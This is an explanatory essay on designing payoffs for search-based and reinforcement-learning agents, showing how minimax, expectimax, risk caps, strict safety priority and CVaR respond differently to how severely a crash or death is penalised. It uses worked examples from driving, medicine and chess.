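# Designing payoffs for agents that plan by search, and making them register how bad an outcome is

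## How search uses payoffs, and when their size matters

A search-based agent chooses actions by generating possible futures, scoring them and acting towards the one with the best score. Chess programs do this, as do many route planners and robot controllers. The scores come from payoffs, which are numbers the designer assigns to each final outcome. The agent's behaviour depends on these payoffs and on its predictions of where each action leads.

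Payoffs rank outcomes, for example by scoring a crash as worse than a delay. They can also express severity, which is how much worse one outcome is than another, such as whether a crash is as bad as ten delays or ten thousand. Misjudging severity changes what the agent does in some kinds of search, but not in those that use only the ranking.

### The search tree

Search starts from the agent's present situation. Each available action leads to a new situation, which can lead to others through further actions, an opponent's replies or chance events. These branching continuations form the search tree, and its end points are called leaves. If a leaf is the end of the game or task, the designer's payoff applies directly. The agent then works backwards, calculating each earlier situation's value from the values of the situations that come just after it. Once every action available now has a value,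 the agent takes the highest-valued one.

Few real problems can be searched all the way to the end. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities and a game of forty moves about 10¹²⁰. A machine examining one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed stopping after a set number of moves and using a formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate how good each unfinished position was. His example counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts the same total for the other side.

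Many later programs kept this shape. The lecture slides *CS 580* give the usual form as a weighted sum of features,

Eval(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s),

where each f measures something about the situation s and each w is the weight that the designer puts on it. An ideal evaluation function would return exactly the value that a full search would have found.

### Minimax needs only the order

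Search passes values back up the tree differently depending on who or what controls each branching point. In slides for a Stanford course, Charikar and Sadigh (2019) use a game small enough to solve by hand. A player picks one of three bins, someone else then picks one of the two numbers inside it, and the player receives that number.

| Bin | Numbers inside | Worst case | Average, if both are equally likely |
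|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 and 50 | −50 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −5 and 15 | −5 | 5 |

Suppose the other person is an opponent who wants the player to do badly. Each bin is then worth its lower number, and the player should take B, for a guaranteed 1. This rule is called minimax. The value of a situation is the minimum of the values that follow it when the opponent moves, and the maximum when the agent moves. Shannon worked through a slightly larger case, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White's moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search alternates between minimum and maximum for as many moves as time allows.

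Taking a maximum or a minimum requires only comparisons, so changing the payoffs without changing their order leaves the agent's choice the same. The −50 in bin A could become −5 million and the player would still take B. Shannon relied on this property when he included checkmate in his formula by giving the king a value of 200, noting that "anything greater than the maximum of all other terms would do".

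### Expectimax needs the distances

If the other person picks at random instead, bin A is worth 0 on average, bin B 2 and bin C 5, so the player should take C. In this method, called expectimax, the agent still takes the maximum at its own turns, but where chance decides, it multiplies the value of each possible next state by its probability and adds up the results.

The other person may be more likely to pick one number than the other. Let q be the probability that they pick the lower number. Bin A is then worth 50 − 100q, bin B 3 − 2q and bin C 15 − 20q. Bin A is best when q is below about 0.44, bin C when q is between about 0.44 and 0.67, and bin B when q is higher. Minimax gives the same answer as setting q to 1.

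An expectimax agent averages payoffs, so the distances between them matter, and a change that preserves their order can reverse its choice. Zhu shows this in *Uncertainty and Utilities*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, using two gambles with even odds. The first pays 0 or 40 and the second pays 20 or 30. Their averages are 20 and 25, so the agent takes the second. Squaring the payoffs gives 0 or 1,600 for the first gamble and 400 or 900 for the second. This keeps the payoffs in the same order but makes the averages 800 and 650, so the agent takes the first. A minimax agent would choose the second gamble both times because its worst payoff is higher (20 against 0, then 400 against 0).

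Shannon's value of 200 for the king illustrates this for a very bad outcome. In a variant of chess with dice, one move might win a queen (+9) but carry a probability p of losing the king (−200), while a quiet move is worth 0. An averaging agent gambles whenever 9(1 − p) exceeds 200p, which happens when p is below about 4.3%. If the designer had set the king's value at 2,000, the agent would gamble only when p is below about 0.45%. The choice between 200 and 2,000 makes no difference in ordinary chess, where both are large enough, but with dice it determines how much risk of losing the game the agent accepts for a queen.

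The same requirement applies to the evaluation function. In a minimax search, it only has to rank unfinished positions correctly. An expectimax search that stops early averages the function's estimates and may include true final payoffs in the same average, so the estimates have to approximate expected payoffs on the same scale as the final payoffs.

One possible response to the problem is to rank outcomes instead of assigning them numbers. In *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) consider a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Any numbers assigned to these outcomes fix how many cures make up for one death, and they argue that such numbers are necessarily biased when only the order is meaningful. They are criticizing Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the results of many sampled continuations and so depends on payoff sizes, as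 expectimax does. They propose choosing the action whose outcomes most often beat those of the alternatives. They point out that this rule would accept a treatment that kills 49% of patients if it cures more than half.

The order-only rule still implies an exchange rate between cures and deaths. When the alternative is no treatment, it recommends treating whenever cures outnumber deaths, as an averaging agent would with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1. Joppen and Fürnkranz also offer a second version in which the designer can mark some gaps, such as the one between death and every other outcome, as larger than others, which again requires a judgement of severity.

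### What the numbers mean

If the sizes of payoffs matter, something should make one set of sizes right and another wrong. The ordinalist economists of the early twentieth century, including Vilfredo Pareto, doubted that anything does. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes their challenge. A person who picks tea over coffee reveals that they rank tea higher, but no such choice could show that tea is worth twice as much to them.

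Choices between gambles show more. Someone who would give up a sure coffee for a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of nothing has revealed something about distances. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned this observation into a theorem in 1944, and Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result earlier. Russell and Song, in *Rational Decisions*, list the conditions that preferences have to meet:

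- For any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Preferences do not run in circles: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
- If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain.
- Swapping one prize in a gamble for another that the agent likes equally well leaves the gamble as good as before.
- Of two gambles on the same pair of prizes, the agent prefers the one with the higher chance of the better prize.

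If an agent's preferences satisfy all of these, a utility function can assign each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected number. A gamble that yields outcome Sᵢ with probability pᵢ has utility p₁U(S₁) + … + pₙU(Sₙ). The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) adds that the preferences determine these numbers only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes no choice between gambles. Doubling Zhu's payoffs and adding 7, for example, gives averages of 47 and 57, and the agent still takes the second gamble.

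The zero point and the unit can therefore be chosen freely, but changing the ratios between gaps changes the agent's preferences. Squaring the payoffs changes those ratios, so it describes a different agent, one that prefers the gamble on 0 or 40. For an agent that averages payoffs, these ratios express how severe an outcome is. The condition about in-between outcomes also suggests a way to measure them, which is to find the probability at which a gamble becomes as good as a sure thing.

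Of the theorem's conditions, the one that rules out circular preferences is the easiest to justify. *Preferences and Utility* describes the money pump: an agent with circular preferences will pay a little for each swap around the circle, end up with what it started with, and go round again, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. Other conditions fit human behaviour less well. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, which Zhu includes, most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires U($3,000) to exceed 0.8 × U($4,000) and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both. A designer who collects preferences from people may therefore find that they don't meet the conditions under which the theorem guarantees a utility function.

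The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated them as objective chances, while many later theorists read them as degrees of belief. A search-based agent has only its model's estimates, which can be wrong even if the utilities are right.

### Payoffs spread over time

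In many tasks the agent receives payoffs during the run as well as at the end. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a number it receives. The number received at one step is called the reward, and the total over a whole run is the return. A value function gives the exact or estimated return expected from a state onwards, and an estimated one can be used as the evaluation function in a search. The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1. Each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step before it, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. This keeps the total finite when a task has no end.

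Engineers who write planners more often minimise total cost than maximise total reward. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that for all the standard ways of totalling costs, switching the sign and maximising gives the same best plans. Discounting, however, can change the best plan, because the discount factor γ, which the designer may have picked for mathematical convenience, affects how bad it is never to reach the goal. In their example, a robot starts on square 0 of a row numbered 0 to 5 and has to reach square 5, where costs stop. A step from square x costs x + 1, and the robot can stay on square 0 by pushing against the wall, which costs 1 each time. Without discounting, the robot should walk, because the walk costs 15 while the cost of staying put grows without limit. With γ at 0.9, staying put for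 ever costs 10 and the walk about 11.4, so the best plan never reaches the goal. With γ at 0.95, the totals are 20 and about 13.1, so the best plan is to walk.

Rewards and payoffs are similar, but they can affect an agent's choices at different times. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates decision-time planning, where an agent uses its model to compare futures while acting, from background planning, where it uses the model to improve itself away from the real environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise places background planning in training, where it improves the value function or the policy (the rule for choosing actions). Minimax and expectimax plan at decision time, so if a designer corrects a payoff, the next search uses the new number. A trained policy continues to reflect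 the old reward until someone retrains it. Some systems combine the two kinds of planning. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, searches at decision time using value estimates it learned in training, and those estimates can still reflect an old reward.

### Three places for the fault to lie

When a search-based agent does something its designer regrets, the cause may be a wrong prediction of what will happen. Zhu reports a small test with the arcade game Pacman. Against a ghost that moved at random, a minimax Pacman and an expectimax Pacman each won all five games, with average scores of 493 and 503. Against a ghost that hunted Pacman, the minimax version again won all five and averaged 483. The expectimax version, still predicting random moves, won only one of five and averaged −303. Five games per pairing is a very small sample, but the gap is wide, and it came from the expectimax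 version's wrong prediction of how the ghost would move.

The fault may instead be a wrong estimate for an unfinished situation. Shannon's example is an exchange of queens. If the search stops just after White captures, the formula shows White a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Searching one move further removes the error. More generally, as *CS 580* notes, the quality of the evaluation function matters less the deeper in the tree it is applied, and a search that reaches the end of every line does not need an evaluation function.

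Deeper search and better predictions don't correct wrong payoffs for the outcomes themselves. A medical planner that gets +1 for a cure and −1 for a death will prefer a treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills 49% to no treatment, even if it searches far ahead and its survival figures are accurate.

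## Putting numbers on bad outcomes

A designer who wants better numbers than the medical planner's +1 for a cure and −1 for a death can go through four steps:

1. List the outcomes that matter and the people they matter to.
2. Choose two outcomes as anchors and give them fixed numbers, such as 0 and 1.
3. Place each of the others by asking people at what odds they would accept a gamble.
4. Ask further questions whose answers the numbers already imply, and see whether the real answers match.

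The same arithmetic applies to a planner's payoffs and to training rewards, because expectimax and reinforcement learning both try to maximize the expected total. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox outlines a similar sequence for reinforcement learning and warns that the field has no best practices yet.

### Listing what matters

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing every objective anyone can name and asking why each one matters. For a car journey, the list might include avoiding traffic and avoiding construction. Both matter because traffic and construction make the journey longer, so the designer replaces them with a single objective, minimising time. The designer then chooses a measurable quantity for each remaining objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

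A measurable stand-in can misrepresent how bad an outcome is. One of Shi and Knox's examples uses peak acceleration or jerk (how fast acceleration changes) to represent collisions. A car slows much less when it hits a pedestrian than when it hits a wall, so either measure would make the pedestrian collision look milder.

An agent gives no weight to anything missing from its payoff. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a payoff that counts progress but ignores passengers' experience, so the car isn't penalized for harsh acceleration and braking. The paper lists eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. The people affected include pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents, as well as passengers and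 manufacturers.

Designers can easily overlook people who never use the system. The textbook Foundations of Computational Agents describes route planners that send drivers down side streets whenever the main road is slow. Each search may find the quickest route, but the objective it minimises leaves out the effects on people who live along the way.

The opposite mistake is to count the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues imagine a payoff with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Damage to the car in a crash then counts twice, while an injury to a pedestrian counts once. Dropping the collision penalty would leave out harm to people, and dropping the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, then removing the repairs part because the repair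 penalty already covers it.

Shi and Knox propose a way to remove duplicates automatically. The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which, and an algorithm picks the set that takes the least effort to use while still covering every variable of interest. A variable counts as covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered. Speed and following distance might therefore stand in for collisions. This substitution is safe only if the diagram includes every important cause. If it omits ice, the same speed and distance will lead to more crashes in winter, and a payoff without a collision term will not reflect them.

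### Asking at what odds

In what economists call a standard gamble, a respondent states the odds at which a gamble becomes as good as a sure outcome. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes one with a choice between €30 for certain and a lottery that pays €5,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The respondent names the p that makes the two equally attractive. If €5,000 has utility 1 and €0 has utility 0, that p is the utility of €30. Someone who answers 2% gives €30 a utility of 0.02, over three times what it would be if utility were proportional to money.

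In general, let A be the bad outcome, B the sure one in the middle and C the good one, with p the probability of C. At the indifference point,

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A),

where G is the payoff for a whole run. Once two of the outcomes have numbers, the answer fixes the third. To price a bad outcome, the designer can use B and C as the anchors and solve for A.

In Knox's driving example, a crash is worth −50, staying parked 0 and a successful trip 10. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash then scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the agent chooses driving over staying parked. Few people would take that risk for an ordinary trip.

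### A ten-kilometre drive

Take a drive of 10 km, with staying parked worth 0, arriving worth +1 and crashing halfway worth −c. The indifference equation becomes 0 = p − (1 − p)c, so p/(1 − p) = c. The agent breaks even at c successful trips for every crash. Each successful trip covers 10 km and the one that crashes covers 5 km, so the break-even rate is

(c + 0.5) × 10 km per crash.

With a reward of 1 and a crash penalty of 100, driving is worthwhile even for an agent that expects to crash once every 1,005 km. For the agent to require a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty has to be about 100,000. Knox and colleagues used this calculation to check the rewards in published driving research and found that the rewards did poorly. An infinite penalty would remove the need to choose a number, but an agent that averages over outcomes would then refuse every trip with any chance of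 a crash.

The same calculation works on other rewards. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the training reward gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road. If these were the only terms and staying parked scored 0, setting off would have a positive expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a vehicle was below about 71%, or, if the risk was to a pedestrian instead, below 62.5%. The reward also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, so these thresholds are not the trained agent's actual tolerances.

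The training algorithm may also change the numbers. Knox warns about clipping, which limits rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a crash penalty of 100,000 becomes 1, and the break-even rate falls to 15 km per crash.

Giving the parked car a payoff of 0 is also a judgement. Knox and colleagues consider a trip to a drug store, which might be for a snack or for urgently needed medicine. If missing the trip is worth −9 and c is still 100, the agent will accept a crash every 96 km. Scoring partial success also takes judgement. A payoff proportional to the distance covered gives the same average score to a car that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes, so they value being left halfway at less than 0.5.

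Giving every crash the same penalty also hides large differences in harm. *How to Brake?* (2025) makes the collision penalty in its training reward proportional to the square of the relative speed, so a collision at 60 km/h gets four times the penalty of one at 30 km/h. Impact energy scales the same way, but it is only a rough guide to injury, and the designer still has to choose how much weight to give this penalty relative to the others.

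The payoff for a crash should not depend on how likely the crash is. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026), a planner that searches while driving divides its crash penalty by the number of steps until the crash, on the grounds that later crashes are less likely in practice. A crash ten steps ahead therefore gets a tenth of the penalty for a crash at the next step. But averaging over simulated futures is already meant to account for likelihood. When the simulation correctly predicts a later crash, the smaller penalty makes the planner underestimate how bad that crash is.

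### Money, healthy years and lives

Harms are measured in different units. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking traffic law alone include fines, lost time and sometimes imprisonment. They suggest expressing everything about driving in money, so that the payoff is the expected change in net profit across everyone affected.

Governments already put a number on deaths, called the value of a statistical life. It comes from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, scaled up to one whole death, so it is not the amount someone would accept in exchange for dying. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million in 2020, or $11.60 for removing a one-in-a-million chance of death. That chance is called a micromort, and the lecture slides *Utilities and rationality* list micromorts among practical uses of utility.

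If the 10 km trip is worth $20 to its passenger and a crash would kill one person, then using this figure, c is 580,000 and the break-even rate is one fatal crash per 5.8 million km. The designer gets these numbers without asking passengers about tiny risks, but their accuracy depends on how well earlier researchers asked about them.

Measuring outcomes in money leaves out how much a sum matters to the person who gains or loses it. *Utilities and rationality* notes that losing an amount usually changes a person's utility more than gaining it. The same repair bill does more harm to a poor household than to a rich one. People with more money can pay more to avoid a risk, so valuing harms by willingness to pay can give the safety of richer people more weight.

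Health services often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0, and a person's total is the sum of the values for each year they are expected to live. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* explains two ways to give an illness a value between 0 and 1. In a standard gamble, someone who is indifferent between living with the illness and taking an 80% chance of full health with a 20% chance of death gives the illness a value of 0.8. In a time trade-off, someone who finds ten years with frequent headaches as good as seven healthy years gives the headaches a value of 0.7. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a disease that makes the skin blister, used the time trade-off in 2022. Interviewers varied the number of healthy years until the respondent found the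 two lives equally good.

Some people rate certain states as worse than death. The indifference equation can be used to value such a state if death is the sure outcome B, with a value of 0, and the state is A. With full health at 1, G(A) = −p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of full health at which the person is indifferent between death and the gamble. Someone who would choose death unless the gamble offered at least an 80% chance of full health gives the state a value of −4. If the scale stops at 0, the agent cannot register that death would be better than the state.

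QALYs leave out much of what makes a life go well. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) described three physically healthy people with increasingly dull jobs and distant relationships. Survey respondents typically guessed the three people's life satisfaction at 10, 8 and 6 out of 10, yet the paper notes that all three could reasonably count as 1 on the QALY scale. Another objection, from *Foundations of Computational Agents*, is that sighted people tend to give blindness a low value, and using that value implies that a year of a blind person's life is worth less.

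People who decline to put a number on a bad outcome can end up undervaluing it. The textbook's example is whether to pay for making schools safer in earthquakes. Many officials are reluctant to explicitly weigh money against children's lives, and when they avoid doing so, they tend to give those lives too little weight.

### Answers that change with the question

People don't seem to have a fixed set of utilities, because the numbers they give depend on how they are asked. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients valued seven health states both by standard gamble and by marking a point on a visual scale, and the visual scale gave lower values for every state. *Evaluation of Preference and Utility Measures for Transoral Thyroidectomy* also found lower values on the visual scale, and suggests that people answering gambles are averse to risk and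 overestimate small chances. The difference would matter to a planner. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, curing an illness valued at 0.8 justifies at most a 20% risk of death, but if the same illness is valued at 0.6, the limit is 40%.

Willingness-to-pay questions and standard gambles also give different values. *Valuing the Prevention of Non-fatal Road Injuries* (Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, 1995) compared what people said they would pay to prevent road injuries with their answers to standard gambles, in a survey that the UK Department of Transport commissioned in 1991. The two methods rest on the same theory, but their values differed substantially and systematically.

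Cooper and colleagues show that who bears the risk also matters. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 people in the UK about five life situations, from A (best) to E (worst), and death. One question offered a choice between staying in E and a gamble that led to either D or death. The chance of death started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, down to 1 in 1,000,000, until the respondent accepted the gamble. When respondents made a medical decision for themselves, the median answer corresponds to refusing a 1-in-2 chance of death but accepting 1 in 5. When they decided as policymakers for a whole population, it corresponds to refusing 1 in 10 but accepting 1 in 100.

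In utility, the median drop from E to death was 2.2 times the rise from E to D in the first case and 30.6 times in the second. Both figures are rough because the steps were wide. A person who refuses 1 in 10 and accepts 1 in 100 could have a ratio anywhere between 9 and 99. Some of the difference between the two cases may reflect a moral view that people should be more careful with others' lives than with their own. A designer should therefore ask about the kind of decision the agent will make.

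The survey also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Suppose someone's ratio is 2.2 at every step from death up to A. With death at 0 and A at 1, E comes out at 0.56, D at 0.81, C at 0.92 and B at 0.98. With these numbers, the person would give up C for a gamble on A with up to about an 8% chance of death. If they refuse that gamble, no single set of numbers fits all their answers. Cooper and colleagues asked four extra questions of this kind, mostly about outcomes that were not neighbours, and fitted a model to each person's eight answers. By the usual standard, the fit was good for 53% of participants.

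Some inconsistency is noise. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) treats each choice as reflecting the person's true expected utility plus a random error, so one odd answer doesn't invalidate the rest. It also assumes that each improvement adds less utility than the one before, which implies that everyone is averse to risk. The method would therefore misdescribe the 21% of participants in Cooper and colleagues' survey who showed no overall aversion to personal risk.

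### Very small probabilities

A requirement of one crash per million kilometres means about one crash in 100,000 trips of 10 km. Few people have a feeling for such odds. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely serious accidents were at a chemical facility and tested whether they could judge which plants were safer. People could do this only with fairly rich context, and Kunreuther and colleagues recommend comparing the risk with others on the same scale. Cooper and colleagues did this in their survey, for example by telling respondents that a UK adult aged 20 to 49 has a 1 in 100 chance of dying within ten years.

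Comparisons help people read the odds, but people may still give small chances too much weight. Cooper and colleagues found no study that had measured this effect for probabilities below 1 in 100. They estimate, by extrapolating from results for larger probabilities, that a typical person might treat one in a million like 1 in 500. A designer who took that person's answer of one in a million at face value would set the severity at about a million, when the person's own judgement was closer to 500.

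Designers can keep the odds familiar by chaining several gambles. Suppose a person is indifferent between staying parked and a gamble with a 1 in 50 chance of a scraped bumper and otherwise a successful trip. They are also indifferent between a certain scrape and a 1 in 50 chance of a minor injury, and between a certain minor injury and a 1 in 50 chance of a serious crash, again with a successful trip as the alternative. Each answer makes the gap below a successful trip 50 times larger. If a successful trip is worth 1 and staying parked is worth 0, the crash is worth 1 − 50³, or −124,999. Errors also multiply, so if the true answers were all 1 in 100, the gap should have been eight times larger.

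### Comparing outcomes in pairs

People may find it easier to say which of two outcomes is worse than to name odds. Shi and Knox use such comparisons to fit the weights in a training reward. They assume that the payoff is a weighted sum, so a choice between a cheap slow trip and an expensive fast one gives information about the weight on time relative to money. Each question cuts the remaining range of possible weights roughly in half, so the method needs few questions. It skips any question that earlier answers have already settled, so the answers can't contradict each other, but this also means that an inconsistent respondent goes unnoticed.

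*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) compares two ways of getting a reward function from a language model. Either the model writes the reward directly, or it chooses between pairs of imagined outcomes and an algorithm fits weights to its choices. One task was giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, with a hidden reward that put health risks first. For both methods, the model received the same detailed description of the hidden reward, more precise than a person could be expected to write. Each reward's score measured how closely its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the hidden reward's ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The reward fitted to the model's choices scored 0.84, compared with 0.21 for the one it wrote directly.

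Comparisons also did better in most of the other tests. But in a traffic task where the hidden reward depended only on average speed, the directly written reward scored a perfect 1.00, against 0.97 for comparisons. The choices came from a language model or from the hidden reward itself, so it is still unclear how well people would judge imagined outcomes, some of which could never happen. The score also measures only order, so a reward could rank all 500 runs correctly and still penalize a rare disaster far too little for an agent that averages over possible outcomes.

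### When people disagree

The people affected may each have consistent utilities and still disagree. To add their utilities together, the designer must also decide how to put them on a common scale, because each person's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Cooper and colleagues rescaled the utilities so that everyone's varied by the same amount across the UK's present spread of life satisfaction, which they describe as giving each person an equal vote. They then calculated the level of satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual spread, which averages 7.45 out of 10. From the policymaker answers, they got 6.53 by averaging people's utilities and 5.69 by taking the median. So the same survey answers support quite different policies, depending on how the designer combines them.

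Sometimes the disagreement makes no difference to the decision. *Foundations of Computational Agents* recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the utilities and seeing whether the best action changes. If a car on the 10 km route crashes once every 500,000 km, driving is better than staying parked for anyone whose c is below about 50,000. If the people affected put c anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000, they all want the car to drive. If some of them put c at 100,000, those people would want the car to stay parked, and someone has to decide whose number the car uses.

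## Choosing between a penalty, a hard limit and a measure of risk

When the people affected can't agree on what score to give a crash, a designer may look for a rule that doesn't need one. The planner could put avoiding a crash ahead of every other aim, keep the probability of a crash under a cap, or judge each plan by its worst outcomes. A choice between two plans shows how these rules differ from a finite penalty. Plan A has a 99% chance of scoring +10 and a 1% chance of a crash, which scores −500. Plan B always scores +3.

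| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, disaster at −500 | 4.9 | 3 | A |
| Average payoff, disaster at −1,000 | −0.1 | 3 | B |
| Strict priority for avoiding disaster | 1% risk | no risk | B |
| Cap of 2% on the risk | under the cap, averages 9.9 | under the cap, averages 3 | A |
| Cap of 0.5% on the risk | over the cap | under the cap, averages 3 | B, or a mixture |
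| Average of the worst 5%, disaster at −500 | −92 | 3 | B |

In the rows with a cap, the cap replaces the penalty, so a disaster scores 0 and plan A averages 9.9.

### Finite and infinite penalties

If the disaster carries a penalty of c, plan A's average payoff is 9.9 − 0.01c, so an agent that maximizes average payoff chooses plan A whenever c is below 690.

Under a finite penalty, any change in a plan's risk changes its average payoff. When c is 500, cutting plan A's risk from 1% to 0.9% adds 0.51 to its average. A big enough gain can also outweigh any risk. With the disaster at −1,000, plan A has a lower average than plan B, but raising plan A's prize from 10 to 20 puts it ahead again.

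An infinite penalty rules out such trades, but it also makes the average payoff minus infinity for any plan with some chance of disaster. A plan with a 1% risk then scores the same as one with a 99% risk, so an agent with no perfectly safe option has no basis for choosing.

### Strict priority for safety

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, avoid this problem by giving each outcome two numbers. A disaster scores (−1, 0), and a safe outcome scores (0, r), where r is its ordinary payoff. The agent averages each number over a plan's possible outcomes, then compares plans on the first average and uses the second only to break ties. Plan A averages (−0.01, 9.9) and plan B averages (0, 3), so the agent takes B, and would do so however large A's prize was. Between two risky plans, it takes the one with the lower chance of disaster.

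This scoring follows from an assumption called Safety First, under which any chance of disaster, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. The assumption breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about in-between outcomes. No gamble between +10 and the disaster is as good as a sure +3, because any chance of disaster makes the gamble worse, and without that chance it is just a sure +10, which is better. A designer therefore can't ask people what chance of disaster would make them indifferent between the two.

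The drawback is that a tiny difference in risk outweighs any benefit. An agent offered a million at a 1% risk of disaster or a penny at a 0.9999% risk takes the penny. In the paper's grid example, leaving any of several coloured squares carries exactly a 10% risk, so some routes tie on safety and the reward can decide between them. But exact ties are unlikely when a planner estimates risk by sampling simulated futures, so the reward would rarely matter and sampling error would settle many of the choices.

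Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only aims that can't be traded off, and they say such aims may be less common in practice. They cite an earlier algorithm that allows some slack in each aim before turning to the next. This makes the rule more usable, but the designer has to choose how much slack to allow.

### A cap on risk

A designer can instead ask for the highest average payoff among plans whose risk stays under a set level. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process, which describes a task by its states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. It has one reward to maximise and limits on the expected totals of other rewards. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a robot that must maintain a success rate while running cheaply.

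Risk below the cap doesn't count against a plan. Under a 2% cap, a plan with a 1.9% risk and an average payoff of 3.01 beats plan B, which has no risk and a payoff of 3. The designer can avoid this by keeping a penalty for the disaster alongside the cap.

A 0.5% cap rules out plan A, but it allows a coin toss between A and B. The toss has a 0.5% risk and an average payoff of 6.45, more than twice B's, so the best plan is to randomise. No fixed penalty gives this result. The agent always takes A when c is below 690 and always takes B when c is above 690. At exactly 690, A, B and every mixture of them score 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the even mixture. Szepesvári makes the same argument for the general case and describes a method that keeps adjusting the penalty as it improves the policy.

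Randomising can be hard to justify to the people it affects, and Szepesvári mentions accountability and explainability as reasons to avoid it. But he shows that even checking whether any policy without randomness meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

The best policy under a hard limit can also depend on where other runs start. In Szepesvári's example, an agent that starts on the left can move right, which adds 1 to its reward but takes 1 from a second total. The average of that second total across runs must not fall below 0. An agent that starts on the right adds 1 to both. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right from there two-thirds of the time. If 75% do, it moves right one-third of the time, because fewer runs start on the right to make up for the losses.

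A planner that searches again before every move has to keep track of the risk it has already taken. If it gets a new 0.5% risk allowance at each of 100 moves, it can plan each time to use the whole allowance now and be careful later. Its total risk could then reach about 39%.

A cap of zero gives the same choice as strict priority whenever a perfectly safe plan exists. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, both rules send the agent around an unsafe region, while a penalty or a looser cap can let it cut through. If every plan carries some risk, a zero cap rules them all out, whereas under strict priority the agent picks the safest.

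### The worst 5%

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average payoff over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For plan A, the worst 5% consists of the 1% chance of disaster and 4 percentage points of ordinary success:

(0.01 × −500 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92.

The designer chooses the share. A larger share raises plan A's score, which passes plan B's score of 3 when the share is about 73% and equals the ordinary average when it is 100%.

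Switching to CVaR makes the agent more cautious, but someone still has to put a number on how bad the disaster is. With CVaR at 5%, the agent takes plan A only if the disaster's payoff is above −25, compared with −690 for the ordinary average.

Outcomes outside the chosen share also don't affect a plan's score. Raising the prize to a million in the best 95% of cases leaves plan A at −92. Suppose an unrelated failure has a 5% chance of ending the run at −1,000, whichever plan the agent picks. If plan A's own disaster is milder than that, the failure makes up the worst 5% of cases under both plans, and the agent becomes indifferent between them.

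In a task with several steps, the designer can apply CVaR to the whole run or to each step. If a run consists of carrying out plan A ten times, the worst 5% of runs average about −455. Applying CVaR to each step gives ten times −92, or −920, because the total is calculated as if every step went badly.

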